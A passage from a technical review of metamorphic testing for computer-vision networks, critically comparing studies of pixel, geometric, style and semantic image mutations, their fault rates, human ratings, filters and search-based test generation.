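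Results for the same network also differ between studies. Autumn was by far the worst of DeepRoad's three networks in rain and the best of the three in the rain tests by Liu and colleagues. Rambo had only 27 rain violations in DeepTest, the fewest of any network, yet going from light to heavy rain changed its steering too much in 51.5% of the later tests. The weights of these networks were public or easy to reproduce, so the most likely reason is that each team generated rain differently and compared it with a different starting image.

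Woodlief and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They ran 50,000 tests of each mutation on the same five networks with the same cut-off. Pasting in a car caused 877 failures, pasting in a pedestrian caused 280, and repainting a car caused 53. Repainting is really a pixel mutation confined to one object, but these counts don't clearly show that semantic mutations find more faults than pixel mutations. A pasted car hides part of the scene, unlike a repainted one, so the two mutations differ in severity as well as in kind. The researchers also report false-alarm rates by network, not by mutation, and most of the problems they describe, such as wrong perspective and missing shadows, affect only pasted objects.

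A fault hunt is much better at proving that a fault exists, because one good pair of inputs is enough. When ten stray points outside the road made a pedestrian disappear from Apollo's output, Baidu had a fault to fix, regardless of how many other scans passed or how another study set its tolerance.

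## Experiments that compare families on the same classifiers

A tester would have to run all the mutation families on the same networks, count failures in the same way and keep the mutations equally strong to rank them. Two experiments come fairly close. Wang and colleagues tested three image classifiers with pixel, geometric, style and semantic mutations, and asked people to rate the mutated images. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022), in *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, tested ten networks with pixel, geometric and style mutations, and checked both the label a network gave each image and the parts of the image it relied on. The results conflict over geometric mutations, which seem almost ineffective at exposing faults in the first experiment and highly effective in the second.

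### Ten mutations rated by people

Wang and colleagues tested whether image editors guided by language models could replace older mutation tools, using ten mutations. Six already had dedicated tools: raising contrast, rotating the image by 180 degrees, applying Van Gogh's style, adding snow to ordinary photographs, adding snow to street scenes, and closing a person's eyes. The other four altered photographs of dogs by moving the dog to a library, dressing it, putting glasses on it, or giving it bionic legs.

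Four editors attempted all ten. One was InstructPix2Pix, and in the other three a language model (LLaVA, CogVLM or GPT-4V) described the edited picture and Stable Diffusion drew it. Asking GPT-4V for the edited picture in an ordinary chat failed every time. It returned either an entirely new image or a message that it could not make one.

Twenty doctoral students with experience of vision systems and software testing then scored the images from 0 (complete failure) to 5 for alignment, faithfulness and validity, the three standards described earlier. Two students rated each mutation, and no student rated more than one. Each mutation used 50 source photographs, which gave 250 mutated images for the six older mutations and 200 for the four new ones.

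Ten of the questions were hidden checks in which the "mutated" image was an exact copy of the original. The correct scores for a copy are 0 for alignment, 5 for faithfulness and 5 for validity, and every student passed. An editor that scores near 0, 5 and 5 has therefore mostly returned the photograph unchanged.

The scores are better for comparing editors on one mutation than for comparing mutations. Different pairs of students scored contrast and snow, so a gap between those scores could come from the students rather than the mutations. The scale also went up to 5 so that students could distinguish up to five versions of the same mutation, which means a 4 partly indicates that a version was better than the others. The paper doesn't report how closely the two students in each pair agreed.

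Some differences are too large for these problems to matter. When changing contrast, the ordinary formula scored 4.9 for alignment and the best editor scored 1.2. None of the editors could rotate a picture. Three of them scored at most 0.1 for alignment and mostly returned the original, while InstructPix2Pix produced meaningless images, which scored 0.9 for validity.

Snow on street scenes is more worrying, because tests of driving systems have relied on it. The older tool, a cycle-consistent network, added snow and scored 4.2 for alignment, but it scored 0.2 for faithfulness because the raters thought it had changed nearly everything it should have left alone. The best editor scored only 2.1 for faithfulness when it added visible snow. DeepRoad's snow came from a related kind of generator, so this result adds to the doubts about its violation counts.

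### Fault rates on three classifiers

Wang and colleagues then ran eight of the mutations on three classifiers trained on ImageNet: ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and two transformers, Swin Transformer and ViT. They left out the closed-eyes and snowy-street mutations, which don't suit general photographs. The fault rate is the share of mutated images on which the testing tool DeepHunter reported a fault. The table combines the ratings with the fault rates, and each range covers the three classifiers.

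| Mutation | Tool | Alignment | Faithfulness | Validity | Fault rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Formula | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0–8.4 |
| Rotation | Formula | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Van Gogh style | Older style transfer | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 6.8–8.4 |
| Van Gogh style | CogVLM | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Snow | Cycle-consistent network | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 14.4–16.0 |
| Snow | InstructPix2Pix | 0.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.6–4.4 |
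| Snow | LLaVA | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Library background | InstructPix2Pix | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 11.2–13.2 |
| Library background | LLaVA | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.4–5.2 |
| Clothes | InstructPix2Pix | 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.8–2.0 |
| Clothes | CogVLM | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 8.6–9.8 |
| Bionic legs | InstructPix2Pix | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.2–2.8 |
| Bionic legs | CogVLM | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 10.1–10.9 |
| Glasses | InstructPix2Pix | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 1.2–1.6 |
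| Glasses | CogVLM | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.5–4.9 |

Snow had the highest fault rate, 16%, but the images that produced it scored 0.1 out of 5 for looking like snow. The cycle-consistent network that made them had been designed for driving scenes, and it added almost no snow to general photographs. The rate is therefore very weak evidence of how snow affects these classifiers.

It is less clear what the rate does measure. If the pictures look unchanged but the label changes, the classifier has a real fault that doesn't involve snow. The network redraws every pixel, so it may have softened fine detail or left a faint texture that people don't notice. The average scores could also hide some ruined pictures. If one image in ten had scored 0 for faithfulness and the rest 5, the average would still have been 4.5. The paper doesn't report ratings for the images that caused faults, so we can't tell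 these explanations apart.

InstructPix2Pix also returned the snow photographs nearly unchanged, and its rate was about 4%, so passing a photograph through this editor seems to change a few labels whatever the instruction. LLaVA's snow was visible at least some of the time, but its rate was only 4.8%, so snow itself may have added very little.

The results for dogs suggest another problem, which is that many of the faults may have come from accidental changes to the dog. For glasses, InstructPix2Pix followed the instruction much better than CogVLM, changed less of the rest of the picture, and caused about a third as many faults. For clothes and bionic legs, CogVLM followed the instruction slightly better, but its faithfulness scores were much lower and its fault rates several times higher. An editor that redraws the muzzle while adding a jacket may have turned one breed into another, in which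 case the classifier is right to change its answer.

Background replacement by InstructPix2Pix has the highest fault rate of any mutation that people could actually see, but its images scored only 2.6 for validity, the lowest of the four editors on that task. Suppose 10% of the images were invalid. A violation rate of 13.2% would then put the rate among the valid images somewhere between

(0.132 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 3.6% and 0.132 / 0.90 ≈ 14.7%

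depending on whether the invalid images all caused violations or none did. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses the same division by the valid share to allow for an automatic checker that sometimes accepts bad edits.

Another limit is that the experiment placed every dog in a library, and other backgrounds could be easier or harder. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) finds that a pairing of objects and backgrounds chosen for its difficulty on some classifiers is also difficult for others. A tester could choose backgrounds this way instead of by hand.

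Wang and colleagues conclude that semantic replacement is about as effective as the traditional mutations and a useful complement to them. The fault rates support the claim of similar effectiveness only loosely, because semantic replacement used dog photographs, whereas contrast, rotation, style and snow used general ImageNet photographs. Dog breeds might be easier or harder to classify than other objects.

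Each rate also seems to be based on few images. All 48 published rates for contrast, rotation, style, snow and background are multiples of 0.4%, which is one image in 250, so the test set probably had 250 images. If so, the rotation result comes from a single image for each classifier. With 250 images, a measured rate of 6.0% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 10%, and one of 8.4% with roughly 6% to 12%, so the experiment can't distinguish the rates for contrast and artistic style. Background replacement leads contrast by 9 to 16 images per classifier. Using three classifiers doesn't triple the sample, because all three were tested on the same images.

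### Equalising the pixel changes

A strong mutation would normally expose more faults than a weak one, whatever its family, so Wang and colleagues tried to make the mutations equally strong. They used a filter in DeepHunter that limits how many pixels change and by how much.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, define the filter with two counts. L₀ is the number of pixels that changed, and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel. For an image with n pixels, the mutated copy passes if

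L∞ ≤ 255 when L₀ < α · n

L∞ < β · 255 otherwise

The tester sets α, the fraction of pixels that may change without limit, and β, which limits the change to each pixel, as a fraction of 255, when more pixels change. Both are between 0 and 1. In a 224 by 224 image with α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 1,003 pixels may take any new value. If more than that change, each must change by less than 51, so adding 40 to every pixel is allowed but adding 60 is not.

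This works for brightness and contrast but badly for rotation, which can put a white pixel where a black one was, changing the value there by 255. A half-turn should pass a strict version of the filter only if the photograph looks nearly the same upside down.

Xie and colleagues were aware of this. In their text, they allow one affine change per image, assume that its settings are mild enough to preserve the content, and compare later pixel changes with a copy moved in the same way. Their pseudocode differs slightly, in that it first compares the newly moved image with the unmoved one and updates the reference copy only if the image passes. If no attempt passes, it returns the image it started with.

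Wang and colleagues don't publish their limits or explain how the filter treated rotation. If their 180° rotations went through the check in the pseudocode, most would have failed, and the classifier may then have received the original photograph and given the original label. That would explain the 0.4% fault rate. If the filter exempted rotation, the mutations were not equally strong, and the low rate would need another explanation, such as small angles. The instruction for the editors was to rotate by 180°, but the paper doesn't state the angle used in the fault experiment.

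The 0.4% is also hard to accept as a measure of rotation because the random one-pixel shifts discussed earlier changed the label for 2.1% of images, even on a large ConvNeXt network. Turning a photograph upside down is unlikely to change the label only about a fifth as often.

The filter explanation is also incomplete. Replacing the background with a library greatly changes the pixels across much of the picture, so a strict filter should have rejected most of those images too, yet they produced some of the highest rates. Perhaps the generated images bypassed the filter, or its limits were loose. Either way, pixel change is as poor a measure of severity here as in the GCert tests.

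### Automatic scores for the mutated images

Human ratings are expensive, but Wang and colleagues found that three common automatic scores could not replace them, at least for these editors.

The Inception Score passes each image through a trained classifier called Inception. It rises when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary across the whole set:

IS = exp(average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

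Here p(y|x) is the classifier's probability distribution over labels for one image, p(y) is the average of these distributions over all images, and KL measures how much p(y|x) differs from p(y). If the classifier is certain of every label, the score is 10 when the labels are spread evenly over ten classes and 1 when every image gets the same label.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the mutated images with a set of real ones. The Inception network turns each image into a list of features, and the score compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the two sets:

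FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

InstructPix2Pix scored best on the Inception Score, with 23.9 against 13.7 to 14.8 for the others, but worst on FID, where lower is better, with 94.0 against 88.1 to 89.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the contradiction to both scores mixing the quality of images with their variety. A dog can be dressed in many ways, while a rotation has only one correct result, and a more varied set of images can score better without being more valid.

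Both scores have further drawbacks for metamorphic testing. The tests are meant to confuse classifiers, but the Inception Score falls when an image confuses the Inception classifier, even if a person can see the dog in it. FID worsens when images differ from the reference photographs, so a perfect edit that puts dogs in libraries could score badly because real dogs are rarely there.

The remaining score uses CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers. If a picture matches the phrase "a dog wearing clothes", the two lists should point in similar directions, which cosine similarity measures:

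similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The CLIP scores hardly differed between editors. For clothes, three editors scored 0.49 and InstructPix2Pix scored 0.50, although the human raters had given InstructPix2Pix the lowest alignment score of the four. To measure faithfulness, the researchers separated the dog from the background and compared the part that should have stayed the same. These scores all fell between 0.95 and 0.97, while the human raters' scores for the same edits ranged from 2.5 to 4.5. A tester would therefore have little basis for using CLIP to decide which of these images to keep.

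The paper proposes having a language model describe each mutated image and using the description to judge the edit. Later evidence suggests caution about automatic judges. *EditInspector* (2025) tested a model on a balanced set of 120 image-edit examples. The model answered "yes" to 111 and rejected only 3.3% of the examples it should have rejected. Further training raised this to 56.6%, so the model still accepted more than two in five of them.

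### Newer editors and newer tests

The editors in this experiment are now badly out of date. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) tested several editors on nine kinds of active editing task, with strict pass marks. Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 811 of 1,800 attempts, and InstructPix2Pix passed none. Another benchmark, *PaintBench* (2026), includes the rotations that every editor failed in 2024. InstructPix2Pix scored 6.1 and 7.0 on its two rotation tasks, while Qwen-Image-Edit scored 81.7 and 79.7.

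Alignment has improved more clearly than faithfulness. *GeoEdit* (2026) tests moving and rotating objects in real photographs, and reports that Nano Banana often gets the perspective wrong or alters the object itself, for example by distorting a laptop screen. *MIEScore* (2026) reports that preserving the original attributes is still a critical problem for practical editing. In its evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 45.7 for transferring a background and 61.8 for transferring a style, so background replacement remains one of the harder edits. A repeat of the 2024 experiment would probably find much better alignment everywhere, but it would still need to check whether accidental changes affected the fault rates.

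The number of useful tests also depends on the generator. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* found that on ImageNet, diffusion models generated more valid, misclassified images than the two older kinds of generator it tried.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) reports much larger effects from semantic changes. The method starts with a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds another object, an adjective or a setting, and a filter drops captions that read unnaturally. An image generator makes pictures from the remaining captions, and an object detector discards any in which it can't find a dragonfly. The program keeps the image that most misleads an older ResNet-50 classifier and repeats the process. By the third round, the dragonfly may sit on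 a porcelain teacup among tiny orbiting planets.

Accuracy fell by about 45% on these images. It fell for all the classifiers, including ConvNeXt, ViT and others that were not used to choose the pictures, so modern classifiers still have many semantic weaknesses. The figure is not comparable with the 13.2% for library backgrounds, because this method searches for hard cases and combines up to three changes. It also generates a new picture from a caption instead of editing the source photograph, so an odd-looking dragonfly can cause a failure as easily as the teacup can. The detector can confirm that the object is present, but not that the picture changed only in the intended way.

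### Checking what the network relied on

Yuan and colleagues kept the mutations simple and changed the oracle. Besides the labels, their test compares the regions of the image that led the network to each label, so a classifier fails if it gives the same answer for very different reasons. The procedure has five steps:

1. An explanation tool called DeepLIFT gives every pixel a contribution score, positive if the pixel supports the label and negative if it counts against it.
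2. A standard thresholding technique, Otsu's method, picks a cut-off for that image and separates the supporting pixels from the rest.
3. Two clean-up operations fill small holes between supporting pixels and delete isolated specks. The patches that remain are the "visual concepts", such as an ear or a wheel.
4. If the mutation moved the pixels, the program moves the patches back. After a 90° rotation to the left, for example, it rotates them 90° to the right.
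5. The program calculates the intersection over union of the two sets of patches, as a tester would for detection boxes.

The contribution scores add up to a fixed total:

Σ cₚ = φ(x) − φ(∅)

Here cₚ is the contribution of pixel p, φ(x) is the network's score for the label on the image, and φ(∅) is its score on a meaningless image. The ideal way to divide this total among the pixels comes from game theory and treats them as players in a team. It would require trying every subset of pixels, and a 224 by 224 image has 2^50,176 of them. DeepLIFT approximates the result with a single backward pass through the network. The whole check still slows testing by a factor of about four on the largest networks, from roughly 6,000 images a minute to 1,600 for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs.

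Steps 2 and 3 turn individual pixels into patches because the pixels would be too unstable to compare directly. When Yuan and colleagues erased everything except the patches, the label stayed the same in about 96% to 98% of cases, and when they erased only the patches, it changed in 92% to 100%. With DeepLIFT's raw pixels, both figures were around 50%. Patches that covered the whole image would also pass both tests, but the researchers describe most patches as small fragments.

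To decide how much overlap is enough, the researchers showed students pairs of regions, one from a photograph and one from its mutated copy. Fifteen doctoral students judged whether the network had relied on the same things in 2,500 pairs, with three students judging each pair. Ten other students with varied backgrounds saw 2,500 pairs for two seconds each. Agreement was substantial in both groups, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nearly everyone thought the regions were different when the overlap was below 0.2, so 0.2 became the threshold. For example, if each set of patches covers 1,000 pixels and the two sets share 300, the overlap is 300 / 1,700 ≈ 0.18, which counts as a violation.

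### What the five types of mutation did

The ten networks were image classifiers that many testing studies had already used. Five used ImageNet photographs, three used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and two read handwritten digits. Yuan and colleagues applied pixel mutations, affine transformations, weather filters, style transfer with 72,521 different styles, and adversarial perturbations. They didn't include semantic mutations.

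The label changed for about 1.5% of the mutated images. Of the rest, 20% to 30% had an overlap below 0.2. In a batch of 1,000 mutated images, an ordinary metamorphic test would report about 15 violations, and the region check would add about 200 to 300 more.

The pattern of overlap depended on the type of mutation. These results cover only images whose label stayed the same:

| Mutation | Overlap of the regions before and after |
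|---|---|
| Blur, brightness and contrast | Mostly around 0.5, but spread over the whole range |
| Weather filters | Much the same as blur, brightness and contrast |
| Affine transformations | Largest share below 0.2, and second-largest share at exactly 0 |
| Style transfer | Never above about 0.8 |
| Adversarial perturbations | Mostly close to 0 or close to 1, with the largest share at exactly 0 |

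Style transfer always moved the regions at least a little, which the researchers link to the texture bias of such networks. They suggest a stricter threshold of 0.8 for safety-critical uses such as driving. At that threshold almost every restyled image would count as a violation, so the test would no longer separate good networks from bad ones.

The experiment offers some direct evidence that the families disturb different things. In this table, weather filters behave like pixel mutations, although a tester might class them with style, and their results differ from those of restyling the whole picture. However, similar overlap doesn't prove that blur and fog expose the same weakness, since two mutations could each score 0.5 by disturbing different patches.

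### Is a shift of attention a fault?

The best example of the region check's value is a photograph of a hovering hummingbird. A network labelled it correctly, relying on the bird's head and body. When the photograph was rotated by 90°, the network still output "hummingbird" but relied on a flower with an outline much like the bird's. Yuan and colleagues cut out the flower, gave the network only that piece, and got "hummingbird" again, although it contained no bird. A test that compared only the labels before and after the rotation would have missed this fault, because the label didn't change.

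Their ambulance example is less convincing. In the original photograph, the network relied on the wheels, the siren and the cross. After the researchers brightened the picture, the network no longer relied on the siren or the cross, but it still chose the label "ambulance". They treat this as a defect and describe the second answer as a guess among car-like labels. But bright light can wash out a siren, and a careful person would then look for other clues. A network that can recognise an ambulance from several features is more robust than one that always needs the same feature.

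The published figures also make guessing unlikely as a general explanation. A network that guesses between two equally likely labels changes its answer half the time, and more often if there are more options. Since only 1.5% of all mutated images changed the label, lucky guesses can account for at most another 1.5%. About 20% to 30% of the images had low overlap, so in most of those the network must have had a consistent reason for its answer, either good evidence elsewhere in the picture or a misleading cue such as the flower.

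Telling good evidence from a misleading cue takes a further test, because the human raters judged only whether the regions differed, not whether the new region was a bad reason for the label. Yuan and colleagues argue that a network with shifting regions will eventually mislabel other images. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. A tester could take images with low and high overlap, mutate them again and count the mistakes. If low overlap predicted more mistakes, it would be a useful warning even without a wrong label.

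The explanation may also have changed when the classifier did not. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies metamorphic relations to explanation tools. If changing a supposedly important feature doesn't affect the prediction as expected, the explanation is unreliable. The erasing tests in the 2022 experiment are a similar safeguard, and DeepLIFT's patches passed them well. But nobody knows how often the overlap would fall below 0.2 after a change that should do nothing, such as adding 1 to every pixel. Alavi includes such a control in a procedure for finding misleading cues, and counts an edit only if it changes the network's output more than an irrelevant edit does. Without such a control, the 20% to 30% is best read as the share of cases to investigate.

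The region check can't replace the label check either, because a network can rely on the same part of an image after a dog is blurred and still predict a different breed. Yuan and colleagues dismiss this case as infeasible, but when labels did change, the overlap between regions was sometimes close to 0.8, far above the threshold for calling two regions different.

### Why the two experiments disagree about geometry

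Wang and colleagues found that rotation caused faults in 0.4% of images, the lowest rate of any traditional mutation. Yuan and colleagues found that affine transformations produced the largest share of images with an overlap below 0.2. Both findings can be true because the first study checks the network's label and the second checks which region of the image the network relied on. For example, a network that recognises a rotated dog by its tail instead of its ears still gives the right label, so only the region test records a fault.

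The region test may also be stricter for geometric mutations than for the others. Moving the patches back is only approximate, since rotation blends neighbouring pixels and the network's downsampling makes its response depend on exactly where an object lies. The resulting position errors lower the scores of small patches most. If a patch of 5 by 5 pixels lands 3 pixels too far right and 3 too low, it overlaps the original patch in only 4 of the 46 pixels the two cover, and scores 0.09. A patch of 40 by 40 with the same error scores 0.75. Brightness and contrast changes leave everything in place, so they avoid this problem.

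Enlarging or shifting a photograph can also push a wheel out of the frame. The missing patch lowers the overlap even though the network can't rely on a wheel that is no longer in the picture, and the paper doesn't describe removing such patches from the comparison. Some of the apparent strength of affine transformations could therefore come from cropping. Comparing only the part of the scene visible in both images would control for this.

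The label test in the other experiment probably errs in the opposite direction, for the reasons given above. If DeepHunter's filter rejected most rotations, few rotated images reached the classifiers. Even if it didn't, a result of one image in 250 would be weak evidence that rotation is harmless.

The experiments also differed in how severe their mutations were. The half-turn in the first experiment is far more rotation than a steady camera would produce, unless the filter replaced it with something milder. Yuan and colleagues took their settings from earlier testing studies and mutated each photograph only once. Their mutations changed 1.5% of labels overall, well below the 6.0% to 8.4% that contrast alone changed in the other experiment, which suggests that their mutations were gentler or their images easier. The networks also come from different periods, and ConvNeXt was noticeably more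 stable than ResNet50 under the one-pixel shifts described earlier.

The most useful missing figure is the share of affine mutations that changed the label in the 2022 experiment. The 1.5% combines all five mutation types, so the affine share could be well above or below it. Yuan and colleagues gathered 10,000 label-changing pairs for each network, which would have taken roughly 670,000 mutated images at a rate of 1.5%. With that many images, even a small difference between the types would have been clear in their data.

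## Searches that choose the mutation automatically

Most of the experiments above applied a fixed list of mutations and counted the failures. A search program instead uses the result of each run to pick the next mutation. This can find failures in fewer runs, but the results are harder to interpret. A program rewarded for every violation of the metamorphic relation will keep choosing mutations that cause violations, even when they do so by ruining the image rather than by exposing a real fault.

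### Learning from earlier failures

In *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, Spieker and Gotlieb chose mutations with a contextual bandit, a learning method named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to divide coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. A contextual bandit also receives a description of the situation before each choice, called the context, so it can learn which action suits which situation. Their tool works like this:

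1. A trained network converts a photograph into 512 numbers, which are the context.
2. The bandit picks one of seven actions: blur, greyscale, inverted colours, a left-right flip, an upside-down flip, rotation or shear.
3. For rotation and shear, another bandit picks the angle.
4. The tool mutates the photograph and runs the system. The reward is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.
5. The bandit updates its estimate of what works on such photographs.

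The bandit picks at random 10% of the time, so it keeps trying mutations that have earned low rewards. The reward for an angle that causes a failure is 10,000 at 5° and halves with every further 5°, which favours the smallest angle that causes a failure.

On SqueezeNet, a small classifier tested with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the bandit found upside-down flips the most effective. Spieker and Gotlieb also applied every mutation to every picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the classifier then got wrong, with rotation and shear set to 30°:

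| Mutation | All pictures | Most affected class | Least affected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-down flip | 51.1 | Horse, 92.4 | Airplane, 14.9 |
| Rotation | 40.4 | Deer, 69.0 | Cat, 17.7 |
| Inverted colours | 36.3 | Dog, 70.3 | Airplane, 16.5 |
| Shear | 30.7 | Truck, 55.2 | Automobile, 5.0 |
| Greyscale | 12.1 | Bird, 28.1 | Airplane, 4.7 |
| Blur | 10.5 | Frog, 17.7 | Ship, 6.0 |
| Left-right flip | 3.1 | Dog, 6.8 | Ship, 0.9 |

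The most effective mutation is the vertical flip and the least effective is the horizontal flip. Both are geometric, so the mutation family explains less here than the training pictures do, which show horses facing either way but hardly ever upside down.

The classifier was right on 96.6% of the original pictures, 72.9% after random mutations and 54.0% after the bandit's choices. The bandit lowered accuracy much more than random choice did, but the simpler rule of flipping every picture upside down would have lowered it further, to about 49%. Using the worst mutation for each class would have lowered it to about 43%, so the context was useful, but one pass through the pictures was too short for the bandit to make full use of it.

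For an object detector tested on 5,000 photographs, rotation ranked first and shear moved ahead of inverted colours. Part of this may be an artefact if the software used the oversized upright boxes described earlier, which flips and colour changes don't produce. For a round object rotated by 10°, the overlap between the true box and the oversized one is 0.745. The scoring averages ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a perfect detection would pass five of them and score 50%, when a drop of just 5 points counted as a violation.

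Both networks are long out of date, so these rates are now history. The design has lasted better, particularly the reward for small changes.

### Evolving a sequence of distortions

Genetic algorithms can search through whole sequences of mutations. They keep a population of candidate sequences, score each one, combine parts of the best and add random changes. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh, 2025) presents SegRMT, which uses this method to test the segmentation network DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes street photographs.

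A candidate in SegRMT is a list of distortions, each with an on/off switch, a strength and a set of affected pixels. The distortions can add black and white dots or Gaussian noise, blank out rows, columns or regions, and remove a colour channel or add noise to one. Some are called "spatial" in the paper, but none of them moves any pixels, so the search could choose only pixel mutations. The population has 50 candidates and evolves for up to 100 generations.

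To keep the images usable, SegRMT limits the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two images. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. The limit of 20 dB corresponds to an MSE of 650, or a typical change of 25.5 out of 255. Adding 25 to every pixel passes, for example, and adding 26 fails. The search then maximises

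F = (1 − IoU) · PSNR / 20 if PSNR ≥ 20, and F = 0 otherwise

where IoU is the overlap between the network's regions and the hand-labelled ones. The search therefore needs labelled photographs, unlike most metamorphic tests.

The comparison was with three gradient attacks, which use the network's internals to work out how each pixel should change to increase the error:

| Method | Average overlap with the labels (%) | PSNR (dB) |
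|---|---|---|
| No mutation | 79.4 | Infinite |
| Carlini and Wagner attack | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 11.3 | 20.6 |
| Projected gradient descent, best of three settings | 8.5 | 21.8 |
| SegRMT | 6.4 | 24.0 |

SegRMT did more damage with a smaller pixel change, but Mzoughi and colleagues did not compare it with random sequences of the same distortions. Blanked rows and lost colour channels might ruin the output even when chosen at random, so the experiment can't show how much the genetic algorithm contributed. They also did not report which distortions the algorithm selected.

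The fitness formula can also favour an almost unchanged photograph. At the reported averages, F is 0.936 × 1.2 ≈ 1.12. A photograph with a single colour value changed by 1 has a PSNR of about 116 dB, so even with the ordinary overlap of 79.4% it would score higher, at about 1.20. The ranges allowed for each distortion presumably ruled out such small changes.

Even within the pixel family, different mutations can expose quite different weaknesses. A network retrained on SegRMT's images scored 53.8% on images of that kind and between 45.0% and 68.0% on the gradient attacks, but networks retrained on gradient attacks scored only 2.0% to 10.0% on SegRMT's images.

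### What a PSNR limit lets through

Mzoughi and colleagues argue that an image above 20 dB normally keeps its essential content. But PSNR depends only on the total squared change and ignores where the change falls. A Cityscapes photograph is 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high. Suppose a pedestrian fills 100 by 300 of those pixels and is 100 grey levels darker than the road behind. Painting road over the pedestrian changes 1.4% of the picture and gives

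MSE ≈ 0.0143 × 100² ≈ 143, so PSNR ≈ 26.6 dB

The edit changes the correct labels, yet it passes easily and scores better than SegRMT's average image. Brightening the whole street by 26 levels would fail, although everyone could still see the pedestrian.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives two real examples, in which a goldfinch was replaced with a pineapple at a pixel distance of 19 and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. If the images were 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, those distances correspond to peak signal-to-noise ratios of about 26 and 25 dB. Random noise of the same size left the animals recognisable.

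They also prove that a better distance measure can't easily solve the problem. Suppose a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. A program could then classify any image without error by finding the nearest labelled example. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, which would make the test unnecessary.

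Restricting mutations to part of the image doesn't guarantee label preservation either. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) changes brightness and contrast region by region, on the grounds that changing the whole image may alter its meaning. This helps less when a region contains the only pedestrian than when the regions contain sky.

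### Small changes to underwater photographs

A search can also minimise the size of the change instead of setting a fixed limit on it. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* describes MetaVLM, a tool that searches for mutations that change a photograph as little as possible and the model's output as much as possible. Yousaf and colleagues used it on CLIP and BLIP, two models that link images and text and might help a robot collect rubbish from the seabed. BLIP counts the items in four classes (trash, other objects, animals and vegetation), and CLIP gives each class a confidence score.

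MetaVLM can rotate a photograph by up to 5°, scale it by 0.7 to 1.3, shear it slightly or shift it by up to 3%. It can also reduce the resolution a little or apply histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness levels to raise contrast. Those last two are closer to pixel mutations. Each of the six has an on/off switch and a strength, and the size of the total change is

Σ |θ − θₙ| / θₘₐₓ

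where the sum covers the mutations switched on, θ is the setting, θₙ is the neutral setting and θₘₐₓ is the largest permitted deviation from it. A 3° rotation with a 2% shift comes to 3/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.27.

MetaVLM uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II to search for small mutations that have a large effect. The algorithm favours a candidate if any other candidate that beats it on one of these goals does worse on the other, so the search ends with a range of trade-offs between the two.

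The test compared MetaVLM with random search on 30 photographs that BLIP had classified correctly. On a measure that combines the two goals, MetaVLM did significantly better than random search on 16 photographs when testing CLIP and worse on 1. Its advantage was modest for BLIP, where it did better on 11 and worse on 7.

Scaling alone produced 38.1% of the BLIP violations that MetaVLM found, followed by shear with 12.4% and rotation with 10.9%. For CLIP, scaling combined with histogram equalisation produced the largest share, 21.6% at the most sensitive setting. These are shares of all violations, so they partly reflect how often the search tried each mutation.

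The violation rate also depends on how a violation is defined. At the most sensitive setting for CLIP, a change of one percentage point in any confidence score counted as a violation, even if the most likely class stayed the same. MetaVLM's single mutations caused a change of at least one point in 73.3% of cases, but only 5.5% reached three points and none reached five.

For BLIP, any count that changes by at least one is a violation. Enlarging a photograph by 10% pushes about 17% of its area out of the frame, and the count should fall if there was a fish in that area. Yousaf and colleagues report no human check of the mutated photographs, so some of scaling's lead may be false alarms.

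### Following failures through a tree of features

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, search through descriptions of a scene instead of settings for a formula. Their tool, SeFaR, starts with a rule that the system should obey, such as not accelerating when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The tester also supplies a tree of features that shouldn't affect the rule. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, for instance, and type branches into truck, bus and sedan. Each round has four steps:

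1. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, makes ten versions of each of 100 source images, changing one feature.
2. SeFaR runs the system and keeps the images on which it breaks the rule.
3. A vision-language model lists the differences between each failing image and its source, and the program groups similar descriptions.
4. The next round concentrates on the features that came up most often.

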